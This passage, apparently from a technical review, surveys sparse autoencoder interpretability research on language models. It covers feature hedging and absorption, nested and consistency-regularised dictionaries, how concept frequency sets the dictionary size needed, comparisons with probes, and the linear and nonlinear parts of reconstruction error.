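Hedging is harder to detect in language models because their true features are unknown. Chanin and colleagues reasoned that if a latent covers part of a missing feature, it should lose that part once the feature gets its own latent. They trained dictionaries on 250 million tokens, added 64 new latents to each, and continued training for another 250 million. They also continued training an unenlarged copy of each on the same text. They then took the difference between the original latents' decoder directions in the two versions, measured how much of it lay along the new latents' directions, and subtracted the amount expected from random directions.

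They used the decoder because absorption, in their toy models, changes the parent latent's encoder but leaves its decoder direction alone.

One test added a single latent to a dictionary of 8,192. The new latent responded to links to stylesheets in web page code. The old latent that lost the most in this direction responded to "rel", an attribute that such links use but that also appears in other kinds of link. This looks like the relationship between parent and child in the worked example.

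In dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B with between 128 and 65,536 latents, the measure of hedging was much higher at 4,096 latents and below, and it never reached zero. L0 had a smaller effect, although very low values seemed to increase hedging with BatchTopK. A wrong L0 can also cause mixing of features on its own.

Part of the decline with size may come from how hedging was measured. The score is an average over all the old latents, and 64 new latents are half the size of a dictionary of 128 but only about a thousandth the size of one with 65,536. Even if each new latent corrected the same number of old ones, the average would fall as the dictionary grew. The toy experiments are cleaner evidence that a shortage of latents causes hedging, while the language model results mainly show that hedging persists in fairly large dictionaries.

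### Nested dictionaries

Researchers developed the Matryoshka autoencoder, which appeared in the earlier recovery tests, to prevent absorption. It has to reconstruct the activation from several prefixes of its list of latents, such as the first 2,048, the first 6,144 and so on up to the whole dictionary. If ĥₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents, the loss is

loss = the sum of |h − ĥₘ|² over all the chosen values of m

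plus whatever sparsity penalty or auxiliary loss the design uses. Later latents can't help with the earlier reconstructions, so the first ones have to be useful on their own.

A prefix that includes the parent latent but not the child latent discourages absorption. On a child input, the activation is w₁ + w₂. If the parent latent is active, the prefix reconstructs w₁ and leaves a squared error of 1. If the parent is inactive, as it is under absorption, the prefix reconstructs nothing and leaves an error of 2. Absorption still reduces the L1 norm by 0.59, but with λ = 0.2 this lowers the loss by only 0.12, far less than the extra error of 1.

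Bussmann and colleagues tested the Matryoshka design on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, using five prefixes and a full size of 65,536 latents. At an L0 of 40, the absorption rate was 0.05, compared with 0.49 for BatchTopK. Each first letter needed about one latent on average, compared with three for BatchTopK. In the model trained on children's stories, a Matryoshka dictionary with 25,000 latents had one that fired on female words without gaps, as well as separate latents for Lily and Sue.

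The Matryoshka dictionary had modest drawbacks. It explained 70% of the variance instead of 72% and took about 50% longer to train. On almost every measure, its scores improved or stayed stable as it grew from about 4,000 latents to 65,000, while those of other designs often got worse.

Some of the other reported gains are less certain. Matryoshka did especially well on spurious correlation removal and on a related test, targeted probe perturbation, in which researchers delete the latents for one class and check whether only that class's classifier gets worse. Chanin, whose 2026 audit exposed the first test's faults, found that scores on the second could also decline during training, and recommends using neither. The audit did not test the absorption measure, so it gives no reason to doubt the large drop in absorption. But nobody has checked that measure against dictionaries of known quality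 in the same way.

Nesting also brings hedging back, because each small prefix is in effect a small dictionary. Suppose again that the child is present in half of the parent's cases. Let the parent latent contribute w₁ + xw₂ and let a later latent, outside the prefix, point along w₂. On child inputs, the later latent can add whatever is missing from the full reconstruction. When the parent is alone it can't subtract the surplus xw₂, because latent values are never negative. The average errors are

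prefix: ½x² + ½(1 − x)²

full dictionary: ½x²

Their sum is lowest at x = ⅓. The parent latent therefore contains a third of the child's direction, even though the child has its own latent. Training an ordinary dictionary of the same size would not favor mixing the two directions.

In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin and colleagues propose giving the smaller prefixes less weight. In the example, if the prefix's error counts a quarter as much, the best x falls from ⅓ to ⅙. This also weakens the protection against absorption, because the loss now penalizes the parent latent less for not firing on child inputs. Hedging adds some of the child's direction to the parent latent's encoder and absorption subtracts some, so the right weight can make the two effects roughly cancel.

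This worked almost perfectly in a toy model with one parent and three equally common children. When the children had different frequencies, no single weight worked for all of them. The best compromise still left slight hedging of the most common child and slight absorption of the rarest.

They then trained dictionaries of 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B, with five levels and ten seeds for each setting. Giving each level about 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one did better than both the standard Matryoshka design and an ordinary autoencoder on probing, splitting and targeted probe perturbation, and absorption remained low. Results on spurious correlation removal were better with heavier weights on the small prefixes. They could not explain this, but the audit's criticisms make the disagreement with the other measures less worrying.

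### Penalising inconsistency across inputs

Another approach keeps a single dictionary but changes the penalty. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) reports less absorption on Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B after disrupting patterns of co-occurrence in the training text. Jin and colleagues instead target the way ordinary sparsity penalties treat each input separately. On a single child input, these penalties always favor one active latent over two. Only comparing inputs reveals the inconsistency, which is that the parent latent is active on some of its cases and inactive on others.

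Their method, cross-sample consistency regularisation, measures each latent's activity over a whole batch as the square root of the sum of its squared values. Suppose a batch has 80 inputs with only the parent and 20 with both parent and child. The two dictionaries from the start of this section then compare as follows:

| | Faithful dictionary | Absorbing dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| L1 cost | 100 + 20 = 120 | 80 + 28.3 = 108.3 |
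| Batch measure | √100 + √20 = 14.5 | √80 + √40 = 15.3 |

The L1 penalty favors absorption, while the batch measure favors the faithful dictionary. If the child were present in more than half of the parent's cases, the batch measure would favor absorption too. Jin and colleagues' mathematical guarantee has a similar condition, which held for 88% of the pairs of absorbed and absorbing latents they checked.

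Applying this measure to every pair of latents would push unrelated features together. The method therefore pairs each latent only with the one whose decoder direction is most similar, and adds

ρ² × (batch measure of the latent + batch measure of its neighbor)

where ρ is the cosine similarity between their directions, or zero if that is negative. The faithful latents in the example are perpendicular, so they incur no penalty. The absorbing pair has ρ² = 0.5 and a penalty of about 7.6. The extra term therefore also pushes similar directions apart.

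Jin and colleagues compared four methods on Gemma 2 2B, with 65,536 latents, an L0 of 100 and five seeds each. One method, OrtSAE, penalises similar decoder directions regardless of how active the latents are. The output score measures how closely the model's predictions match the originals when reconstructions replace the real activations, with 1 meaning no change.

| Method | Absorption rate | Output score |
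|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.191 | 0.9621 |
| OrtSAE | 0.082 | 0.9615 |
| Consistency regularisation | 0.066 | 0.9628 |
| Matryoshka | 0.036 | 0.9597 |

The new penalty cut absorption by about two thirds without making the output score worse. The penalty's advantage over OrtSAE is uncertain because the confidence intervals for their absorption rates overlap. Matryoshka still had the least absorption. Jin and colleagues argue that it sacrifices fidelity, but its output score fell by only about 0.003, which many users might accept.

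Doubling the penalty's strength from the chosen setting reduced absorption further but began to damage the reconstruction. Jin and colleagues also warn that the penalty may suppress distinct features whose directions happen to be similar. They did not measure hedging, so it is unknown whether their method avoids the mixing that nested dictionaries introduce.

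## Rare concepts and the dictionary size they require

A dictionary can lack a latent for a concept altogether, whereas absorption and hedging are faults in latents it already has. Nobody has a list of all the features in a language model, so researchers usually measure coverage by choosing a list of named concepts, such as the chemical elements, and counting how many have a latent. In the largest study of this kind, whether a concept had a latent depended mainly on how often the concept occurs in text.

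### Searching for named concepts

Templeton and colleagues searched their three Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries for latents that represent particular concepts. For each concept, they gave the model a short prompt, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and noted the five latents with the highest values on the last token. Claude then wrote an explanation of what each latent responds to, and a human rater decided whether any of the five explanations gave the concept, or some part of it, as the latent's main subject. The explanation "Mid-20th century physicists such as Richard Feynman" would not count, but one that said "especially Richard Feynman" just barely would.

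Larger dictionaries covered more concepts, but even the largest, with 34 million latents, had obvious gaps. Claude 3 Sonnet can list all the London boroughs and name tens of streets in many of them, but the researchers found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs.

This procedure misses a latent that ranks sixth on the prompt or has a vague explanation. Because it checks only that the latent is active on the prompt, it also counts a latent that fails to activate on many other mentions of the concept, which absorption can cause.

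Larger dictionaries can score worse on a stricter test. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compares latents with concepts that people have labelled in images, using a score based on F1. For BatchTopK dictionaries on the vision model DINOv2, the score peaked at 512 latents and then declined, while for TopK it mostly kept rising up to 2,048. Splitting could cause such a decline. If three latents share a concept equally, each has a recall of a third and an F1 of at most 0.5. Templeton and colleagues' raters would have accepted any of the three. Rare concepts were a problem here too. For birds with purple underparts, none of the four images retrieved for the matched latent showed the right colour.

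### The frequency rule

To find out which concepts get a latent, Templeton and colleagues took 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. They chose single-word names with few other meanings and a wide range of frequencies. They estimated each frequency by counting how often the name appeared, with a space on either side, in text similar to the training data. This method overcounts a few words, such as "lead".

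Elements that the text mentions often almost always had a latent, while those it rarely mentions did not. In all four categories, a concept became more than 50% likely to have a latent at about the same frequency, which was slightly below

1 / (number of living latents)

For the three dictionaries, this gives:

| Dictionary size | Dead latents | Living latents | Approximate threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
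| 1 million | 2% | 1 million | one mention in 1 million tokens |
| 4 million | 35% | 2.7 million | one mention in 2.7 million tokens |
| 34 million | 65% | 12 million | one mention in 12 million tokens |

Multiplying each concept's frequency by the number of living latents made the coverage curves of the three dictionaries nearly coincide. By the same rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion living latents.

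Templeton and colleagues suggest that the rule may be related to Zipf's law, under which the nth most common item in a collection often has a frequency proportional to 1/n. If a dictionary with N living latents covers roughly the N most common concepts, the rarest of those concepts has a frequency proportional to 1/N. Such coverage would fit a theoretical result that dictionary learning recovers common features first. This argument would explain why the threshold falls as living latents are added, but not why the constant is so close to 1.

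The training loss is another reason rare concepts lack latents. At the threshold for the largest dictionary, a latent for a concept of strength 1 lowers the average squared error by only about 0.00000008. In the earlier splitting example, dividing a concept that is present on 1% of tokens lowers the error by more than that, even if the difference d between its halves has a length of 0.003. Training can therefore favor very fine splits of common concepts over latents for rare ones. This may be why a dictionary has eleven latents for San Francisco and none for some London boroughs.

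### The cost of covering rarer concepts

The rule counts only living latents, so a dictionary with dead ones must be larger to achieve the same coverage. The largest of the three dictionaries has 32 times as many latents as the smallest, but only about 11 times as many living ones. *ELROND* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a diffusion model, a type of image generator. Increasing the dictionary from 2,048 latents to 65,536, also a factor of 32, raised the number of active latents from 1,497 to 9,228 but lowered the share in use from 73% to 14%. The count used only 50,000 inputs, all related to the concept "monster", so some of the apparently unused latents may just activate rarely.

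Better training can avoid much of this waste. Gao and colleagues' GPT-4 dictionary has about 15 million living latents, more than the Anthropic dictionary, which is twice the size. But even if all 34 million latents in the Anthropic dictionary had been alive, the threshold would have fallen by less than a factor of three. Shi and colleagues point out that a low number of dead latents shows only that the dictionary is in use, and that further tests are needed to establish whether the living ones match features.

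Rarer concepts also require more training data. Templeton and colleagues reason that if an autoencoder needs a fixed number of examples to learn a concept, training data must grow in proportion to the number of latents. If 1,000 examples are enough, a concept at the largest dictionary's threshold requires 12 billion tokens of training data, and one that occurs once in a billion tokens requires a trillion.

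The compute needed for training is proportional to the number of latents multiplied by the number of training steps. Going from 12 million living latents to a billion is an 83-fold increase, and if the data grows by the same factor, the compute rises about 7,000-fold. This estimate may be too high, because the most compute-efficient way to reduce the loss in Templeton and colleagues' runs was to increase the number of latents somewhat faster than the number of steps. But a low loss doesn't guarantee good coverage of rare concepts, which contribute very little to it.

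Such a dictionary would also be larger than most language models. With a billion latents for a layer of 4,096 dimensions, its encoder and decoder would have about 8 trillion parameters in total.

Templeton and colleagues think they are probably "orders of magnitude short" of finding every feature in the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. They expect that finding all the features in all layers with current methods would take much more computing power than training the model did. They have no estimate of the total and are unsure whether "all the features" is the right way to think about it.

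### Concepts without a latent of their own

A rare concept without its own latent may still be identifiable from a combination of broader latents, as with New York City in Templeton and colleagues' earlier example. A dictionary with 12 million living latents has about 72 trillion possible pairs, so it could distinguish far more concepts than could each have their own latent.

Combinations of latents are less convenient to use than a single latent. Someone looking for a London borough would have to know which latents to combine, and might get false positives from places that share the same properties. It is also difficult to test whether a combination represents a concept, because some set of latents will nearly always fit a few examples.

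There is a little direct evidence that latents share topics. In preliminary results published in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Nicholas Turner, Adam Jermyn and Joshua Batson measured how reliably some well-studied latents respond to their concepts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated how relevant each concept was to 160,000 snippets of 128 tokens, and the researchers checked whether the latent was active on the relevant ones. The latents matched their concepts imperfectly. Several latents seemed to cover a broad topic together, but it was unclear whether this explained all the gaps. The snippets, about 20 million tokens in total, included too few about the Golden Gate Bridge to evaluate the latent that responds to it, so rare concepts are hard to evaluate as well as hard to learn.

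### Whether the rarest features are out of reach

In the same Anthropic update, Chris Olah argued that most of a network's features might be too rare for any practical dictionary to find. He compared them to dark matter, which astronomers can't see but whose influence they can observe.

Olah used San Francisco to estimate how many features the largest dictionary missed. It had latents for some of the city's neighbourhoods, but Claude can also answer questions about small coffee shops and where streets intersect. If each neighbourhood contains at least a hundred businesses, streets and parks, he reasoned, the model should have at least a hundred times as many features as the dictionary found, each correspondingly rarer. Similarly, Claude could say who Olah was, but the researchers were far from finding a "Chris Olah" latent. The model may also have features for memorised passages, which could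 be numerous and extremely rare. Olah thought these rare features might be the vast majority, though less important because they seldom occur, and that finding features below some frequency may be impossible without a breakthrough in methods.

The weakest step in this argument is inferring which features a model has from what it knows. A hundred streets form 4,950 pairs, and a model can answer questions about many of them by combining two street features, without a separate feature for each pair. It may likewise represent a coffee shop through the neighbourhood, the type of business and the words in the shop's name, and retrieve other facts from its weights when it needs them. The argument is stronger for facts that don't follow from general properties, such as what a particular person works on. Even then, the model might use the combination of a first name and a surname to look up the facts.

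The argument also assumes that the frequency rule holds for concepts about a hundred times rarer than those at the largest dictionary's threshold. Templeton and colleagues tested the rule with single-word names. Heap and colleagues found that dictionaries trained on random networks have many latents for single words, so the rule may partly describe how a dictionary distributes its latents over a vocabulary. Repeating the name test on an untrained model would help to show how much of the rule depends on what the model has learned.

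It is also unclear whether a concept has to be common in the model's training data or in the dictionary's, because Templeton and colleagues trained their dictionaries on text much like the text Claude had learned from. If the dictionary's data is what matters, researchers could look for rare concepts by training dictionaries on text where those concepts are more common. A concept that occurs once in a billion tokens overall, but once in a million in a specialised collection, might then need a dictionary of only about a million living latents.

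Olah thought the critical open question was whether much more efficient methods exist. Templeton and colleagues suggested two directions: splitting the autoencoder into specialised parts, only some of which run on each input, and using information about each activation's effect on the output to learn rare features from less data. So far, the reported gains are much smaller than a factor of a hundred. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) presents a sparse coding method, ConSDL, and counts only directions that recur across seeds with a cosine similarity above 0.7. On the vision model CLIP, ConSDL found about 9,000 such directions, compared with 4,000 for a ReLU autoencoder with a dictionary of the same size.

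Not all of these extra directions are new concepts. In the small language model Pythia-160M, one ReLU latent for baseball matched several ConSDL directions for team names, pitching and field positions. These directions were mostly active on different tokens, as expected if the baseball concept had been split. A method that finds twice as many consistent directions may therefore find fewer than twice as many separate concepts.

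### Comparisons with supervised probes

Researchers can also use probes to look for missing concepts. If a dictionary has a good latent for a concept, a probe trained on only a few latents should detect the concept about as well as one trained on the whole activation. Comparing the two roughly indicates how much information the latents leave out. Probes can also test for concepts that don't correspond to a single word.

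In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page, whether an address is in Manhattan, and whether an athlete plays basketball. The main tests used Gemma 2 9B and Gemma Scope dictionaries of about 16,000, 131,000 and 1 million latents. For each task, the researchers selected the latents, usually 16 or 128, whose average values differed most between the two classes, and trained a logistic regression on the latents' values at the last token. They compared this with five standard methods, including logistic regression on the activation itself.

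The researchers tested whether latents would help someone who already had the standard methods. For each task, they used validation data to choose the best method, once with latent-based probes among the options and once without, and compared the results on separate test data. The score was the probability that the chosen probe would rank a random positive example above a random negative one.

With plenty of balanced training data, the selection procedure chose a latent-based probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average test performance fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues had expected latents to be more useful in difficult conditions, because using a few meaningful latents should reduce overfitting. They tried training sets of 2 to 1,024 examples, classes that made up between 5% and 95% of the data, and incorrect labels for up to half the examples. Latents did not improve the average result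 in any of these conditions. On eight tasks where the test inputs differed from the training inputs, for example by being in another language, latent-based probes often generalised worse than ordinary logistic regression.

Dictionary size had little effect on these scores, while a higher L0 improved them. If the main problem were that small dictionaries lack rare concepts, a dictionary with 64 times as many latents should have done noticeably better. Many of the tasks also involve fairly common concepts. The shortfall therefore seems more likely to come from latents that match their concepts imperfectly, or from information in the unexplained variance, than from missing rare concepts.

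Some concepts were also spread over several latents. Kantamneni and colleagues took three tasks on which the latent-based probes had generalised badly, and had a language model rank eight latents by how relevant their descriptions were. For detecting the phrase "living room", a probe using only the top latent generalised better than one using all eight, which included a latent for objects and materials in scientific experiments. They concluded that the probe for whether a historical figure was a politician needed all eight.

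Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar result in 2025. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained probes to detect harmful intent in users' requests, then tested them on new kinds of jailbreak, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Linear probes on the whole activation were nearly perfect and did better than probes using a few latents, which the team had hoped would rely less on accidental patterns in the training examples. Partly because of this, the team gave fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

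The 113-task comparison used the same layer for every task. A commenter on *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a summary of the project, objected that a model might represent a concept with a few features at one layer but not at another. That would hurt a probe limited to a few latents much more than one with access to the whole activation. The choice of layer did favour the standard methods, because Kantamneni and colleagues used layer 20 after finding that those methods worked best there.

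Another reply was that the results matter little to people who only want to discover features without supervision. A probe is trained on labelled examples, so it can only find a concept that someone has already thought of. Kenny Peng, Rajiv Movva and colleagues defended this division of labour in the title of a 2025 paper, *Use sparse autoencoders to discover unknown concepts, not to act on known concepts*. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni and colleagues accept that more ambitious work on the method is reasonable, but distinguish this from believing that current autoencoders are good.

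This defence is persuasive within its limits, but it makes coverage more important. Researchers can train a probe for a known concept that has no latent, but they may never notice that the dictionary lacks a latent for a concept they don't know about.

Latents may also have advantages that classification scores don't measure. Templeton and colleagues built simple probe directions from the same few examples they used to find certain latents. They could not interpret any of these directions. In most cases, adding the directions to the activations did not change the model's behavior as intended, even where changing the latent worked. They looked at only a few cases, and caution that the comparison applies to probes built from very few examples.

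### How large public dictionaries are

Most researchers use dictionaries that others have trained and released. *Gemma Scope 2*, by McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), covers five models of the Gemma 3 family, with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Every layer has dictionaries of about 16,000 and 256,000 latents. Ordinary sparse autoencoders with about a million latents are available only for the residual stream, at four layers of each model. If the frequency rule holds for these models and nearly all the latents are alive, the million-latent dictionaries would cover concepts that occur about once in a million tokens.

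*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, June 2026) describes dictionaries for three Qwen3 models. The millions in the title are a total across many dictionaries, each with only about 16,000 or 65,000 latents. Qwen3-1.7B has 28 layers with three dictionary locations each, so a full set of the larger dictionaries contains about 5.5 million latents.

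The total number of latents across layers is a poor measure of coverage, since different layers often represent the same concept. When McDougall and colleagues combined latents from several single-layer dictionaries to start training a multi-layer one, many were near duplicates, and the team had to develop a way to filter them out. Coverage at a given layer in the Qwen3 release therefore depends on at most 65,000 latents.

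The amount of data is unlikely to be the main limit for dictionaries of this size. For each model, He and colleagues used 5 to 9 billion tokens. A concept that occurs once in 65,000 tokens appears more than 75,000 times in 5 billion tokens.

Covering many layers takes a lot of computing power and storage, even at these sizes. For the first Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind (2024) used about 15% as much computing power as it took to train Gemma 2 9B, and stored about 20 pebibytes of activations. For *Gemma Scope 2*, it stored about 110 petabytes, roughly five times as much, and trained over a trillion parameters in total, according to its announcement (Google DeepMind, 2025). A single dictionary with a billion latents, for one layer of 4,096 dimensions, would have about eight trillion parameters.

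Developers therefore have to choose between covering many layers and covering rare concepts at one of them. Both Gemma Scope 2 and the Qwen3 release prioritise covering many layers, which helps researchers trace how a model computes something step by step. McDougall and colleagues say that measuring how much their dictionaries miss, and how much this matters in practice, is still an open problem, and they hope other researchers will take it up.

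## What the reconstruction leaves unexplained

Checking a dictionary against a list of named concepts can only reveal gaps that someone thought to look for. Reconstruction error avoids this limit because it measures the difference between the dictionary's output and the activation itself. The error falls steadily as dictionaries grow, but the curves fitted so far level off well above zero. It is unclear how much of the remaining error comes from features that an even larger dictionary would find.

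### Why unexplained variance is not the share of features missed

Squared error weights each feature by how often it occurs and by the square of its strength, so missing rare features adds little to the error. This is how three of the sparse autoencoder designs that Korznikov and colleagues tested on artificial data could explain about 71% of the variance while recovering less than a tenth of the features.

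Conversely, a dictionary might have a latent for every feature but give values that are 30% too low. It would then leave about 9% of the variance unexplained, because 0.3² is 0.09, even though it misses no features. Unexplained variance therefore puts neither an upper nor a lower limit on the share of features missed.

A single direction can also dominate the score. Many language models produce massive activations, which are huge values in a few dimensions at a few token positions, often the first. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that in the middle layers of ten models, 70% to 99.9% of the variance lay along one direction. Autoencoders reconstruct this direction almost perfectly. If it holds a share w of the variance, then

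unexplained variance ≈ (1 − w) × (unexplained share of everything else)

On Qwen-2.5-7B, TopK autoencoders explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. Across the models tested, with 64 latents active, the unexplained share outside that direction ranged from 12% to 33%. The dictionaries were small, with four latents per dimension, and were trained on only 5 million tokens, so larger ones might do better.

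How much this distorts published scores depends on how developers prepare the activations, so a score of 99% can be excellent or mediocre. Delisle and Tan found that removing the dominant direction raised the unexplained share by only 2–5% for Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionaries. The share roughly doubled for Gemma Scope 2 and rose about a hundredfold for Qwen Scope, a set of dictionaries for Qwen models. When they left out the 0.8% of activations with extreme lengths, the increase for Qwen Scope was only about 3%.

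### How the error falls as dictionaries grow

Gao and colleagues trained TopK autoencoders of many sizes on a late layer of GPT-4 and fitted the formula

L = 0.09 + 0.056 C^(−0.084)

L is the unexplained variance, measured after rescaling every activation to the same length so that massive activations don't dominate. C is the compute used to train the autoencoder, as a fraction of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4. The formula describes the lowest error for a given amount of compute.

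At C = 10⁻⁵, the second term is 0.147 and L is about 0.24. At C = 1, where training the autoencoder would take as much compute as pretraining GPT-4 did, L is about 0.15, though this extrapolates far beyond any of the actual runs. Each tenfold increase in compute lowers the second term by 18%, so halving it takes about 3,800 times as much compute. Taken literally, the formula implies that reaching an error of 0.10 would take about 800 million times GPT-4's pretraining compute.

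According to the fit, the constant of 0.09 is error that no amount of compute removes. Gao and colleagues had not been sure that such a term should exist, but including it substantially improved the fit. They suggest that activations may contain other kinds of structure or, in the extreme case, unstructured noise.

Error from noise would look like a constant because enlarging the dictionary reduces it so slowly. With one latent active at a time, halving the error on pure noise in 1,000 dimensions takes about 2⁵⁰⁰ times as many latents. The error falls faster with more latents active, but still slowly. Shi and colleagues report a control in which Gao and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on random Gaussian data with as many dimensions as GPT-2 small's activations. Doubling the dictionary lowered the error by about 3%, compared with about 16% on real activations.

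The value 0.09 is much less certain than the slow decline. For autoencoders trained until they stopped improving, Gao and colleagues fitted another formula, which depends on the number of latents n and the number active, k. Its constant term works out as

0.267 k^(−0.085)

The constant term, which does not depend on dictionary size, is 0.20 for k = 32 and 0.16 for k = 512. It would fall to 0.09 only at a k of about 360,000, far outside the range where the formula applies. With k = 128, the full formula gives an error of 0.34 for 131,072 latents and 0.23 for 16.8 million, and the constant term accounts for 0.18 of each. In both fits, a large part of the error barely changes with dictionary size, but the size of that part differs between them.

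Neither constant can be a true limit for dictionaries of unlimited size. An infinitely large dictionary could contain a latent for every possible direction and reconstruct any activation perfectly with just one of them, as Gao and colleagues point out, but it would reveal nothing about the network.

The same point makes a falling error weaker evidence that a larger dictionary has found new features. Choosing one latent out of 16 million conveys four more bits than choosing one out of a million, so a larger dictionary can describe an activation more precisely even if it finds no new features. For this reason, Gao and colleagues call comparisons of error across sizes unfair. They also found that larger language models need larger dictionaries to reach the same error, and that the error falls more slowly as the dictionary grows.

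### Putting the reconstruction back into the model

A small reconstruction error may still matter if the model relies on what is missing, so researchers also measure how much worse the model predicts text when the reconstruction replaces the original activations.

When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with the reconstruction from their 16-million-latent dictionary, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. They prefer this measure to the more common one, which compares the increase in prediction loss with the increase from setting the whole activation to zero. The same dictionary scores 98.2% on the common measure, but zeroing the residual stream ruins the model's predictions, so even a poor reconstruction looks good by comparison. If zeroing raised the loss by 10, for example, a dictionary that scored 98.2% would still raise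 it by 0.18.

The equivalent-compute figure is also hard to interpret, because loss changes slowly with compute and a modest increase in loss therefore corresponds to a large reduction in compute. The figure covers the damage from replacing activations at one layer, but an analysis that replaces them at several layers is affected by the errors at all of them. Shi and colleagues describe circuit experiments by Marks and colleagues in which removing the reconstruction errors in the residual stream severely disrupted the model.

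At a fixed L0, prediction loss fell predictably as reconstruction error fell, so unexplained variance is a reasonable guide when comparing similar dictionaries. But it is a poor guide to how much a particular direction matters to the model. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Braun and colleagues in which an ordinary dictionary used 593 latents for the direction with the highest variance, while a dictionary trained to preserve the model's output used two. Changing that direction after the first token position had no effect on the model.

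A small part of an activation pattern's variance can have a large effect on the model's output. In 2026, Gurnee and colleagues picked out the part of a concept's activation pattern that most directly affects which words the model produces. According to Shi and colleagues, this part held only 6–7% of the pattern's variance. Swapping it for the corresponding part of another concept's pattern put that other concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, while swapping all the rest did so in 5%. An autoencoder could miss a component like this and still explain over 90% of the variance. Nobody has tested how often that happens.

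A good reconstruction also does not mean that people understand what the latents represent. Gao and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 small by replacing every latent's value with a prediction from a simple rule based on token patterns. At best, the model did better than one that predicts each token from the previous token alone, but it lost most of the benefit of the reconstruction. More expressive explanations of the latents would probably preserve more of that benefit.

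### Linear and nonlinear error

If the error consists mostly of missing features, it should have a recognisable structure. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) looked for this structure in the errors of two published sets of dictionaries, Gemma Scope for Gemma 2 2B and 9B and Llama Scope for Llama 3.1 8B. They ran the models on 300 passages of 1,024 tokens from the Pile, a large collection of text. After leaving out the first 200 positions of each passage, which are easier to reconstruct, they had about 247,000 activations. They fitted regressions on 150,000 of these and tested them on the rest.

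They first tried to predict the error vector e = h − ĥ from the activation h with a linear map:

e ≈ Bh + c

A linear map from the activation h should predict the error well when the dictionary misses a feature whose direction w is perpendicular to all the others, because the missing contribution, (w · h)w, is a linear function of h. The map explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error vectors, depending on the dictionary. It explained less for larger dictionaries and for higher L0, as one would expect if those dictionaries miss fewer features.

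Shrinkage can't explain the result. The Gemma Scope reconstructions were about 10% shorter than the activations, but if the map had only been correcting for this, the errors it predicted would have pointed in the same direction as the activations. Instead, the cosine similarity between the two was about 0.5.

Engels and colleagues then predicted only the squared length of the error, and a linear probe explained 70–95% of its variance. At first sight a linear probe should not be able to predict a squared quantity. But suppose the missing features are on-off features with strengths sᵢ and perpendicular directions wᵢ. The squared length of the error is then the sum of sᵢ² over the missing features that are present. A probe along the vector

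a = s₁w₁ + s₂w₂ + s₃w₃ + …

gives exactly the same sum. Simpler predictors, such as the length of the activation or the number of active latents, did much worse. The identity of the token did better than the probe only in the first few layers.

The error on each token could also be predicted from another dictionary's error, because small and large dictionaries mostly reconstructed the same tokens badly.

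Nonlinear error is the part of the error that the map Bh + c can't predict. In layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, its share of the activation's variance stayed about constant as the dictionary grew at a fixed L0, while the linear part shrank. In other layers, the nonlinear part fell somewhat with larger dictionaries, though fewer dictionaries were available there. A higher L0 reduced nonlinear error.

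For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, with about 60 latents active, Shi and colleagues give the fitted total as

unexplained variance = 0.186 + 2.708 n^(−0.317)

where n is the dictionary size. This falls from 0.31 for 16,384 latents to 0.22 for a million. The fitted limit of 0.186 is higher than the constant level of nonlinear error, so the extrapolation leaves some linear error even in an enormous dictionary.

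Engels and colleagues propose an explanation for the pattern in which an error has three sources: features the dictionary lacks, a dense component of the activation that no sparse sum can capture, and mistakes the autoencoder introduces on features it does have. The linear part of the error would contain mostly missing features and dense structure, and the nonlinear part would contain mostly the autoencoder's mistakes.

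They checked this on data where they knew the true amount of each kind of noise. They treated a dictionary's reconstructions as if they were activations, removed some of the latents, and added noise either to the input, to imitate dense structure, or to the output, to imitate mistakes the dictionary introduces. Their estimates of the two kinds of noise correlated at 0.98 and 0.90 with the true amounts. But the method did not work as expected when they used sums of random directions instead of real latents.

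#### Do the two parts really differ?

Three further tests compared the linear and nonlinear parts of the reconstruction error in trained models. In one of them, across 329 dictionaries, a linear probe predicted the length of the nonlinear part less well than that of the linear part, which suggests that the nonlinear part contains fewer features that the dictionaries missed.

Engels and colleagues also trained separate autoencoders on the linear and nonlinear parts of the error from one dictionary of about 16,000 latents. The two parts were about the same size. The autoencoder trained on the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part, and its latents scored about 5 percentage points lower on automated interpretability. Both differences are in the predicted direction but small. If the nonlinear part contained no sparse structure at all, a new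 autoencoder should have reconstructed it far worse than the linear part.

In the last test, the researchers added one part of the error at a time back to the reconstruction while the model was running. Each part restored the model's predictions roughly in proportion to its size. The nonlinear part therefore matters to the model's predictions, whatever its source.

The split is imperfect, because missing features in superposition can produce nonlinear error. In the first section's example of two opposed features, h = f₁ − f₂. If the dictionary represents only f₁, the error is −f₂, which is entirely due to a missing feature. But if the two features are independent and equally common, the best linear prediction from h explains only half of the error's variance, and the other half counts as nonlinear. Shi and colleagues add that the figures in the 15–72% range are averages of the scores for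 separate dimensions, not shares of the total error.

However, superposition alone would not explain why the nonlinear part stays constant. If that part consisted mostly of missing features, it should shrink as larger dictionaries find them. The constancy supports Engels and colleagues' explanation better than any of their three tests does, although the constancy is clear in only two layers.

#### Attempts to reduce the nonlinear part

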